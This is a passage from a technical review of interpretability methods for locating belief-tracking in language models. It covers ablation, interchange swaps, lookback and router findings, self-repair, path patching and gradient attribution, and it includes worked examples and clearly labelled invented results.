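Deleting the neurons for each domain did several times more damage within that domain than outside it. With four domains, this amounts to a set of double dissociations, and the pattern was similar in all six models. Shared vocabulary could also explain this pattern, because social tasks mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues respond that GPT-2, which represents word meanings but failed the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. But GPT-2 is a much weaker model, so its representations of meaning may be too coarse for the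 comparison. In further controls, Han and colleagues report that the overlap between tasks' neurons followed the domains even after accounting for similarity in meaning.

The replacement value could make the impairment look more selective than it is. When the target task is addition, the partner of "86 + 15" is "86 + 16". A neuron selected for social reasoning may have almost the same activity on both, so the intervention would hardly change it, and anything the neuron contributes equally to both sums can't show up as a loss. However, Han and colleagues say that ablation with means and with zeros, which both remove constant contributions, gave similar results, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on the replacement value.

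Social reasoning had the smallest loss within its own domain, about a quarter of the loss for formal reasoning. The social tasks may share fewer neurons with one another. Redundancy could also explain the small loss, and the selection method could add to the problem by missing redundant neurons. In Gong and colleagues' formula for a primary head and a backup, the gradient for the primary head is $w(1 - b)$, which is zero when the backup is fully available ($b = 1$). The backup's gradient is also zero while the primary head is present, so attribution patching would score both at zero and leave them off the list. If social reasoning has more backups than arithmetic, its most important neurons could be missing from the top 0.1%, and the 7.9% loss would understate the effect of deleting them.

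The same property could produce false selectivity. The gradient reflects how later components respond to a small change, so attribution patching gives higher scores to neurons whose loss the network would not repair on the task being tested. Component $X$ adds 2 logits to both belief and photograph questions, but the network repairs its loss only on photograph questions. If that repair is proportional to the loss, $X$ will score high for belief and low for photographs. The method would select $X$ as a belief component, and ablating it would then appear to confirm the choice. In the same way, the method would select a component like $Y$ as a photograph component.

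There is no direct evidence of uneven repair in Han and colleagues' experiment, and explaining their whole table would take a lot of it. Later components would have to compensate more for damage in the other domains than in the selected one, for four domains and in six models. That would itself be a kind of organisation by domain, located in the compensating components. A smaller imbalance in repair could explain the social row, because the gap there is only 5.9 percentage points.

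Han and colleagues, Tsvilodub and colleagues, and Jamaa and colleagues report no measurements of self-repair. All three compare accuracy before and after the intervention with later components free to respond, so they measure total effects. Han and colleagues' table is therefore good evidence that these models, given the backups they have, depend on partly different neurons for social and for other kinds of reasoning. None of the three experiments isolates how much each neuron contributes in the intact model, which can differ from the total effect of removing it.

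## Experiments that swap belief information between prompts

Deleting part of a model shows what the model can't do without it. Researchers can also replace that part's output with its output on a different prompt, to find which information in it controls the answer. They have used these swaps, called interchange interventions, to trace how language models keep a character's belief separate from the facts. The findings lead to fairly definite predictions about what a deletion should damage.

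### One swap, step by step

Take two versions of the story about Tom's keys. In the first, Tom is out when Mia moves the keys, so he will look in the bowl. In the second he watches her, so he will look in the drawer. The experiment needs three runs:

1. Run the story in which Tom watches, and record one component's output at one token.
2. Run the story in which he is out, and check that the model answers "bowl".
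3. Run that second story again, but give the component its recorded output and let everything after it compute as usual.

If the answer changes to "drawer", the recorded output can make the model answer as if Tom had seen the move. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes the same sequence of two prompts and three forward passes.

If swapping a component's output between prompts changes the model's answer, that doesn't show that the model needs the component, because a backup could take over its function if it were ablated. And a component that outputs the same constant in both prompts can be essential even though swapping it has no effect.

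A swap that only made the model more likely to answer "drawer" would give the same result, so a good experiment uses prompts for which the hypothesis predicts an answer that this effect alone would not produce.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of short stories, called CausalToM, for the experiments in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character could not have seen it filled. Some versions also state whether one character can observe the other.

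The experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, both with and without the added sentence. Each swap used 80 pairs of stories. The layer numbers below are for the 70B model.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It uses these markers, called ordering IDs, to retrieve information through a mechanism the researchers call a lookback. One copy of a marker, the address, sits next to a piece of stored information, the payload. Another copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where an attention head finds the matching address and brings back the payload.

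Answering what Carla believes the cup contains takes two lookbacks. In the binding lookback, the markers for "second character" and "second container" lead to the marker for "second drink". In the answer lookback, that marker leads to the word "coffee".

To test this, they paired the story with one in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and swapped in that second story's residual stream at the last token before the answer. Swaps after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the stream contained the word itself. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is the correct answer to neither story. At that depth, the second story's stream evidently carried something like "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. A general push towards the second story's answer could not explain the change to "beer".

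Other swaps located the earlier steps. In each row of the table, the answer to the original story was "coffee".

| Swapped activity | Layers with the effect | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, after the answer lookback | After 56 | Tea |
| Last token, before the answer lookback | 34–52 | Beer |
| Both drink tokens | 33–38 | Beer |
| Character and container tokens, with drink tokens frozen | 20–34 | Beer |

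The result in the last row depends on freezing the drink tokens. Without freezing, the swap changes the address and the pointer together, so they still match and the model still answers "coffee". An experimenter who left the drink tokens free would conclude that the character and container tokens did not matter. The answer stays the same because the later computation adjusts to the change, not because a backup takes over.

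A third lookback handles what one character can see. In the original story, Carla or Bob could not see the other's actions, while in the partner story that character could. A successful swap changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Swapping the sentence about who can observe whom worked at layers 10 to 23, and swapping the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both sets together did. Prakash and colleagues explain this gap as a mismatch between the address and the pointer, since each single swap changes only one of them. They are less sure about the payload but suspect it is the marker of the character being observed.

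The gap also contradicts the rule of thumb in *PatchLens* that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. Here the information was encoded both at the patched location and elsewhere, and the model needed the two to agree.

In the CausalToM stories described here, Bob either knows what is in the cup or doesn't, and no character holds a false belief. Preliminary tests of the 70B model on BigToM, which does contain false beliefs, gave similar results at similar layers. However, the pointer for the answer lookback occupied quite different directions in the residual stream on the two sets of stories. Deleting the directions found with one set might therefore leave belief tracking intact in another.

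Most of this mechanism isn't specific to reasoning about minds either. Finding the drink that goes with a character and a cup is much like finding the contents of a numbered box, and the binding lookback builds on earlier work on how models track entities. This fits Tsvilodub and colleagues' finding that deleting units selected for belief also hurt entity tracking. The visibility lookback is more likely to be specifically social, because it deals with who saw what.

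### A shared value slot and two routers

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used contexts in which a belief conflicts with a fact, which CausalToM doesn't do. The text states, in random order, that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is actually red. The model then completes a sentence about either Anna's belief or the fact. They tested Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, mostly with 7 billion parameters. The base models needed a few worked examples because they otherwise tended to repeat the colour mentioned last.

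Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream) where a swap between prompts changes the colour the model names. According to their summary, a subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 89 to 95% of its original effect. The lowest single figure for the three main models was 85%, for the transfer from reality to belief in OLMo-2. They conclude that this subspace is a general slot for a value such as "blue", with no label for whose value it is.

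They found the label at the end of the question. To isolate it, they copied a few directions from the last token of a sentence about someone's belief into a neutral question about the cup. The sentence involved a different object and a third colour, say green, so the model would answer "green" if those directions encoded a colour. It answered "blue", Anna's believed colour, in every case. The matching swap, from a sentence about reality into a question about belief, changed the answer to the true colour, also in every case.

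The two subspaces are called routers because they select which value the model outputs. A router applied to the wrong kind of switch had at most 28% of the other router's effect, under the 30% limit set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. In one control, copying belief directions into a question that the model already answered with the belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted Qwen's answer, probably because the copied activity was slightly abnormal. The control was uninformative in Mistral.

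In one Qwen model, a simple classifier could tell from the activity at the colour word whether the colour belonged to the belief or the reality clause, with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. But the swap in the value slot did not depend on this information. A localizer could therefore pick up a difference there that plays no part in choosing the answer.

A value can enter the slot when the text states a belief outright or when the model infers the belief from what the character saw. In the base models, subspaces trained on one kind of belief had 74 to 97% as much effect on the other kind as on their own. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure was only 47% for subspaces trained on stated beliefs and 89% for those trained on inferred beliefs. The two routes into the slot also respond differently to changes in the text. Changing whom the observer saw reversed about 99% of inferred beliefs but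 left 95 to 100% of stated ones unchanged.

### Removing a router

Steele and colleagues also removed the part of the residual stream in the matching router's subspace during an otherwise normal run. They left the value slot and all other components in place, and later components could still respond to the removal.

| Model | Correct belief answers | Correct reality answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
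| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

The model's errors shifted towards the answer for the other frame. It reported the true colour when asked about Anna and the believed colour when asked about reality, so it still had information about both colours. Removing a random subspace of eight dimensions, or a router from the wrong position, had almost no effect. Any compensation that occurred was too weak to keep the answers correct.

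The figures look like a double dissociation, but the description doesn't make clear whether the "wrong-position" router is the router for the other frame. If it is, removing the belief router spares reality answers and removing the reality router spares belief answers, as a claim of selective impairment requires. Otherwise, the table shows only that each kind of answer depends on its matching router.

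The near-zero scores are also puzzling. Without its router, a reality question got the true colour only about 2% of the time. A neutral question about the cup usually gets the true colour, so both belief and reality questions might be expected to default to it when their routers are removed. Perhaps this default itself depends on the reality router. Or setting these directions to zero may have both deleted a signal and actively favoured the other answer, as zeroing a neuron can.

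### What a deletion should damage

If this account is right and the rest of the network doesn't compensate, deletions should have the effects shown in the table. The table assumes that the belief router also handles inferred beliefs, although the router experiments used stated beliefs.

| Deleted part | Stated belief | Inferred belief | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | Damaged | Damaged | Damaged |
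| Belief router | Damaged | Damaged | Spared |
| Reality router | Spared | Spared | Damaged |
| Visibility lookback | Spared | Damaged | Spared |

Steele and colleagues do not report deleting the value slot, so the first row is untested. If a researcher deleted the slot and tested only belief questions, it would seem to be a belief component. A reality question about the same cup would make the mistake obvious.

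Deleting a router should produce the selective deficit that deletion studies look for, though whether the deficit counts as selective depends on the control. A companion paper reports one slot and a shared router for several other contexts, including counterfactuals and pictures. If so, deleting the belief router should also damage answers about what a photograph shows. The deficit would then be selective relative to questions about reality but not relative to the false-photograph task, so it would be wrong to call it a deficit in social reasoning.

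Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activity at the last token before the answer, where the routers are, but the damage they found was still hardly selective. One possible reason is that they zeroed single coordinates of the stream. A router is a few directions spread over many coordinates, so zeroing those coordinates would also remove parts of many unrelated signals.

The two routes into the slot might compensate for each other, though deleting the slot would disable both. Suppose the story has Tom leave before Mia moves the keys and also states that he thinks they are in the bowl. Deleting the visibility lookback might then change nothing, because the stated belief could still fill the slot. In a story without that statement, the same deletion should do serious damage. But sharing a slot doesn't prove that one route takes over when the other fails, and nobody has tested this by deleting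 one route and measuring what the other contributes.

The model's behaviour gives a small hint that the routes' effects don't simply add together. When a story stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then had the character watch somebody repaint it, GPT-4o-mini reported the new colour in 91% of 80 cases. If the character didn't see the repainting, the model kept the stated colour in 84% of cases. When the story restated the belief after the character saw the repainting, the model went back to the stated colour every time.

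### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

Replacing a component's output with one recorded on another prompt avoids some problems of deleting it. The recorded output is a value the component really produces, and researchers can predict the exact answer it should cause. But later components still respond to the change, and the new output may not fit the rest of the story in the prompt. Swapping only some directions within a component adds another risk.

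Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show it in a network small enough to check by hand. The input $x$ sets three hidden units, and the output is a weighted sum of them:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units,

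$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\ 1,\ 0),$$

so that the network's activity along $v$ takes the value it has on another input. With an input of 1 and a partner input of 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has transferred the partner's input perfectly through two units that normally contribute nothing. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the swap moved that difference into the second.

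This also happens in real models. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has to track the order of the two names. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for that information in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream. The percentages show how much of the model's margin for the correct name each swap removed. Above 100%, the model favoured the wrong name on average.

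| Swapped activity | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP layer, swapping one direction had a large effect, although swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that later components could not read eliminated most of that effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. For this direction, the second check removed the part that the name movers did not read.

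Similar swaps in GPT-2 XL changed its answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. A search can even find an effective direction in an MLP layer with random weights. Makelov and colleagues think every MLP layer between two components that exchange information is likely to contain such a direction.

They consider the residual stream safer because all earlier information at a given token has to pass through it. Both belief studies intervened there. Prakash and colleagues also swapped entire residual vectors and got similar results, so a misleading choice of directions can't explain their main findings. The router experiments depend more on selected directions.

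Steele and colleagues offer their deletion as evidence that the model uses the routers in normal runs. The toy network shows why this isn't conclusive. On an input of 1, removing the activity along $v$ changes the hidden units to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to −1 + 1 = 0, even though $v$ played no part in producing the original output. A random direction would be a weak control because it would contain little of either unit. A stronger test would be to remove the part of each router that the relevant attention heads can't read, but this requires knowing which heads those are.

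### Maps that fit too freely

To test a proposed algorithm with a swap, researchers first need a map from the model's activity to the algorithm's variables, for instance from a few directions in that activity to "the second drink". In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm. A perfect match with such a map would not be evidence of how the network works. They conclude that these tests need an assumption about how models encode information.

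Researchers usually assume that models encode variables as linear directions, and both belief studies restrict their maps accordingly. Steele and colleagues also compare against random subspaces and rely on results that the search was not trained to produce, such as the transfer from belief to reality. These are sensible precautions, but the direction $v$ in the toy network is also linear. Restricting the map to be linear keeps it from implementing an arbitrary algorithm, but does not guarantee that the model uses the directions found.

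### The answer depends on the direction of the swap

Swaps can also make an important component look unimportant. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways to run the same experiment. Let $M(r, c)$ be the margin when the rest of the model processes prompt $r$ and one component has its output from prompt $c$. With a normal prompt $n$ and an altered prompt $u$, the two effects are

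$$\text{loss} = M(n,n) - M(n,u), \qquad \text{gain} = M(u,n) - M(u,u).$$

The loss comes from putting the altered output into the normal run, and the gain comes from putting the normal output into the altered run. The loss and gain would be equal if the component's effect did not depend on the rest of the model, so the difference between them is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

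In one test on GPT-2 small, the altered prompts contained three unrelated names and so lacked the right answer. Inserting one name mover's normal output into a run on these prompts produced a gain of 2.575 logits, the largest of any head in the model. Altering the same head in the normal run caused a loss of only 0.294 logits, because its contribution overlapped with what other heads supplied. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by gain, but between 15th and 128th by loss.

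Using only the gain causes the opposite mistake. Heads that detect the repeated name had almost no gain, since the altered prompts contained no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to use. All nine of these supporting heads ranked in the top 26 by loss.

A large interaction alone doesn't identify backup heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues altered all the name movers first, the loss from altering one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected if that head covers for them. But for three of the four heads most similar to name movers, the loss from altering the head barely changed. Across the whole model, whether the heads outside the known circuit helped or harmed depended on the state of the circuit. Altering them lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already altered.

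The interaction has an upper limit. If $\delta_C$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_R$ the change in everything that reaches later layers around it, and $\kappa$ the greatest curvature of the later computation over the range involved, then

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_C\|\,\|\delta_R\|\,\kappa.$$

Closely matched prompts therefore tend to reduce the problem. When the altered prompts only exchanged the two names, the rankings by loss and gain correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.51 for unrelated names. But with exchanged names, all four heads that continue repeated patterns dropped out of the top 26. A belief study that compares a story where Tom is absent with one where he is watching would likewise have smaller interactions, but would miss components that do the same thing in both stories.

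In CausalToM, Prakash and colleagues swapped visibility in only one direction. They replaced the model's activity for a character who could not see the other's actions with its activity for one who could. A successful swap shows that this activity is enough to make the model name the drink. The reverse swap might fail if the model had a second source of the same information, and that failure would be the first sign of a backup.

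## Testing whether a selective deficit survives compensation

Suppose ablating one attention head lowers a model's scores on false-belief questions but not on false-photograph questions. To find out whether the head is selective or only looks that way because the rest of the network compensated, a researcher has to measure the drop in score on each task both with and without compensation. Most of the methods for this come from work on the name-copying task in GPT-2 small. The test below applies them to a suspected belief head, and all the results are invented.

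### Matching the tasks

The test compares false-belief stories with false-photograph stories and with questions about the contents of numbered boxes, which require entity tracking. Every question has two possible one-token answers, and every item comes in two versions with opposite correct answers. In the false-belief stories, Tom either misses the move or watches it. In the photograph stories, somebody takes the photograph before or after the scene changes. In the box questions, the last object to go into the box is an apple or a pear. Averaging over both versions cancels any bias towards one answer. The two versions also serve as partner prompts for swaps.

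For each belief item, the researcher then picks a photograph item and a box item with almost the same intact margin. This gives the three tasks the same average and spread of margins, which rules out the margin artefacts described earlier. None of the items should come from the stories used to choose the head. Suppose each task has 200 items, with an average margin of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

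### Two losses for each task

For each item, the researcher measures how much the margin falls when every later component is held at its intact output (the direct loss) and when those components are free to respond (the total loss). Self-repair is the direct loss minus the total loss. The researcher then averages these figures separately for each task, because a single average for the whole model wouldn't show whether repair differs between tasks.

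### Path patching

An ordinary ablation changes what a head sends to every later component. Path patching changes only what it sends along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to separate a head's direct influence on the logits from its influence through other heads. To test whether the suspected belief head acts through a particular later head, the researcher does four runs:

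1. Run the story in which Tom misses the move, and record every head's output.
2. Run the version in which he watches, and record the suspected head's output.
3. Run the first story again with that recorded output in place and all other heads held at their outputs from step 1. Record what now reaches the later head.
4. Run the first story once more, give the later head this altered input, and let everything after it compute as usual.

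The change in the margin in the last run measures the effect through that later head. The researcher can narrow the measurement further by altering only the later head's query, which helps determine where the head attends. Wang and colleagues used this method to find four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers along the route compute as usual, so their measure of a head's direct effect includes the response of those layers. McGrath and colleagues hold the MLP layers fixed too. In a model whose late MLP layers do much of the repair, Wang and colleagues' measure would count that repair as part of the head's direct effect, and the head would seem to need less repair than it does.

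Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They write the network as a formula and give each occurrence of the input its own copy. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, this gives

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

When all four copies are equal, the formula gives the network's normal output. Changing one copy changes one route. For example, let $f_0$ double its input, let $f_1$ subtract half of what it receives, and replace an input of 2 with 0.

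| Copies set to 0 | Route affected | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 | |
| $x_1$ | From $f_0$ straight to the output | −1 | −4 |
| $x_3$ | From $f_0$ through $f_1$ | 5 | +2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | Both | 1 | −2 |

The direct effect is −4 and the total effect is −2. The route through $f_1$ accounts for the difference, so path patching can measure compensation separately from the loss that triggers it. The effects of the two routes add up exactly to the total because $f_1$ is linear, unlike the later layers of a language model.

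Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test claims that only certain routes through a network matter. They alter all the other routes and check whether the output stays the same. If it does, the chosen routes are sufficient, but other routes may perform the same function. They give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. Similarly, if five heads predict where Tom will look and the majority determines the output, any three of them pass the test, although all five contribute. A belief circuit that passes can therefore have backups outside it.

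### Freezing in stages

Freezing means holding a later component at its intact output during the ablation, as in step 3 of path patching. To find where repair comes from, the researcher freezes progressively more of the network and measures how the loss grows. These are invented belief losses for one head.

| Held at intact values | Belief loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 |
| Final normalisation scale | 0.3 |
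| Scale and suspected backup heads | 1.2 |
| Scale and every later component | 1.5 |

Normalisation restored 0.1 logits, the suspected backups 0.9, and all other later components 0.3. The last row is the direct loss by definition. The shares could change if the researcher froze the sources of repair in a different order, since they can affect each other. If the ablated head acts in the middle of the story, later components can respond at any token from there on, so freezing them only at the answer token would leave some free to respond earlier.

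Rushing and Nanda used a comparison of this kind to show that normalisation contributes to repair. They froze every later component and found that the logit changed by noticeably different amounts depending on whether the scale factor was free or fixed. Gong and colleagues fixed the scale factors to check whether rescaling explained the backup heads' response in GPT-2 small. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, so the backups stood out more clearly. Fixing the scale therefore loses little of the signal from real backups and removes some of the noise.

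### Changing the replacement value and its strength

The researcher repeats the measurements, replacing the head's output with zeros, with its mean over equal numbers of both versions, and with its output on the partner version. Each task needs its own partner versions, because swapping information about Tom's belief into a photograph story might change nothing relevant there, and the photograph task would then seem spared whatever the head does.

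Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that a matched replacement can exclude a head that other methods would flag. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts that mention a number followed by a hyphen, such as an estimate of "40-", which the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced the output of either of two heads with its output on a prompt with noise added, the figure fell to 82.5% or 83.9%. When they used its output on a prompt with a different number instead, the figure stayed at about 88%. They suspect that these heads detect that a number is present without conveying which one. Similarly, a head that only detects stories about people could be mistaken for a belief head. Replacing its output with noise or zeros would disrupt its function, but swapping its outputs between two stories about Tom would not.

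The researcher also moves the head's output in small steps from its intact value to its value on the partner. If the head carries belief information, the belief loss should grow fairly smoothly while the losses on the controls stay near zero. If the tasks differ only when the output goes beyond the partner's value, that difference is a response to activity that the stories never produce.

### Finding possible backups with gradients

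Researchers have to find the right heads or neurons before they can freeze them. Ablating every candidate separately is slow in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching, which Han and colleagues used to select neurons, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. But it can give near-zero estimates for components that matter, which Kramár and colleagues trace to two causes.

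One cause is saturation. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even when a full swap would redirect its attention. The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights with the swapped query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after that step.

The other cause is cancellation, which is closely related to self-repair. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is −1.5 and its effect through later layers is +1.3, so that its total effect is −0.2. If the gradient slightly overestimates the response of the later layers, at +1.499, the estimate of the total shrinks to −0.001 and the neuron disappears from the ranking. AtP\* counters this with GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer as if it were frozen. With $L$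 layers and $\hat I_\ell$ for the estimate without layer $\ell$, the score for one pair of prompts is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat I_\ell|.$$

In a 32-layer model where one later layer provides the whole response, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.5. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.001. The score is therefore

$$\frac{1.5 + 30 \times 0.001}{31} \approx 0.05,$$

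about 50 times the original estimate. This is enough to bring the neuron back into view, but it is still far below both the total effect of 0.2 and the direct effect of 1.5. For a study of repair, the 32 separate estimates are more useful than their average, because the jump from 0.001 to 1.5 shows which layer was compensating. If two layers shared the repair, blocking one at a time would reveal only part of it.

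Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B with a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. It greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. They highlight three of these neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as we would expect if later layers were cancelling most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because different effects tend to cancel on different prompts, and for neurons they recommend plain attribution patching in that case. A belief test also averages over many stories, so GradDrop may be most useful for examining single items where the total loss is surprisingly small.

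*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of repair, which happens inside an attention head. A head divides its attention among tokens with a softmax, so its weights always add up to 1. For example, two tokens might each get a weight of 0.5 and supply the same information, with a value of 1, while a third token has a value of 0. The head's output is then 1. If an experimenter removes the attention score of one of the first two tokens, the other takes over its weight and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the experimenter removes both scores. A story that mentions Tom's absence twice could produce this pattern. Replacing the head's whole output prevents this repair in that head, but it can still happen in any later head that reads the ablated head's output.

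The gradient has the same blind spot. Write $s_j$ for the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ for the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. The gradient of the output $z$ with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Tokens with the same information have the same $g$, so the differences between them are zero, and tokens with different information get too little weight to contribute. GIM, the method Edin and colleagues propose, flattens the weights when it computes the gradient. For instance, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third token, which has different information, then contributes more, and the estimate moves closer to the effect of removing both scores together.

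GIM also treats the normalisation scale as fixed, which removes that source of repair from the gradient, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if a query is 4 times the input and a key is 5 times the input, an input of 3 gives a score of 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the uncorrected gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key.

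On the circuit-finding tasks of the MIB benchmark, GIM's circuits scored an average of 2.13 for how much of the model's performance they preserve. The best rival tested on all the tasks scored 1.56, and ordinary attribution patching between components scored 0.93. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM did about as well as the best rival. Edin and colleagues also found attention self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and data. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each separately, and GIM's gradient predicted the joint damage better than the ordinary gradient did.

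The attention correction seems to contribute the least to GIM's scores. On a question-answering task with a small Llama model, where the method had to identify the words that mattered for the answer, GIM scored 0.69. It scored 0.68 without the attention correction, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the fixed scale. None of these scores measures whether GIM finds backup heads. Gong and colleagues did test this for AtP\*. It was the best of the gradient methods they ran on the intact model, but its AUC was only 0.665. When they applied it both before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the difference, the AUC rose to 0.938, almost the same as for conditional co-ablation. Removing the primary heads during the measurement therefore mattered much more than refining the gradient calculation.

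Researchers can also use the weights to identify candidates before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which a core neuron writes with the directions that later components read. The closer the match, the more strongly the later component responded to the core, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in their four models. A close match doesn't show whether a component passes the signal on or counteracts it, so each candidate still needs testing.

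### Joint ablation and matched control sets

The researcher next ablates the candidate backups alone, and then together with the suspected belief head. What this test can find depends on which candidates the researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues tested whether their IOI circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the remaining margins. When they removed random sets, or all the heads with one known function, the two margins stayed close. When they searched for sets that maximized the difference, it reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin. Most of these sets combined heads with different functions, so a researcher working from a theory of the circuit would not have chosen them.

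The researcher repeats everything with control sets to check that the result isn't just what any disturbance of that size would produce. These sets should contain as many heads as the tested set, lie at similar depths, and do similar damage to the margin and to the model's overall output, as Gong and colleagues' matched wrong sets did. Ideally, they should also change the residual stream by a similar amount. Depth matters because heads in late layers have fewer components after them that could compensate. For each set, the researcher subtracts the control-task loss from the belief loss. If this difference is larger for the tested set than for all of 99 control sets, a result that extreme would occur about once in a hundred times if the tested set were no different from the controls.

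### When a control task counts as spared

Selective impairment means that the control tasks are spared, but a non-significant loss doesn't establish this, because almost any loss will be non-significant in a small enough study. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any change is small. Before running the ablation, the researcher chooses the smallest loss that would matter, $\theta$. The null hypothesis is that the true change is at least $\theta$ in either direction, and the task counts as spared only if the test rejects it.

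Kramár and colleagues use the same logic to bound what AtP\* may have missed. They swap the activity of random subsets of components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. For a difference $d$ with standard error $s$, their test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |d|}{s}.$$

The next step is to find the smallest $\theta$ that can be rejected for every component outside the top of the ranking. This method assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, which is not true of backup components, but a researcher can use the same statistic for the average loss on a control task.

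Suppose the photograph margin falls by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between items, and the researcher has set $\theta$ at 0.2. A loss of 0.2 would lower accuracy from 97.7% to 96.4%.

| Photograph items | Standard error | 90% interval for the loss | $t$ | Spared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | −0.27 to 0.35 | 0.9 | Not established |
| 200 | 0.057 | −0.05 to 0.13 | 2.8 | Yes |

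An ordinary test would find no significant loss in either row, but with 20 items the data are also compatible with a loss of 0.35. Tsvilodub and colleagues' language benchmarks would fail an equivalence test for the same reason, unless $\theta$ was larger than the loss they estimated for theory of mind.

### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for five heads, any of which a researcher might propose as a belief head. Each cell lists the loss on belief questions, then the loss on each of the two control tasks. Every row except the last uses the balanced mean as the replacement, and the normalisation scale is fixed throughout. "Later heads" are the candidates that responded most strongly to each ablation.

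| Measurement (belief / controls) | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 1.2 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Total loss | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.1 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Self-repair | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.1 | −1.2 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Loss with later heads frozen | 1.2 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
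| Loss from ablating only the later heads | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1.2 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
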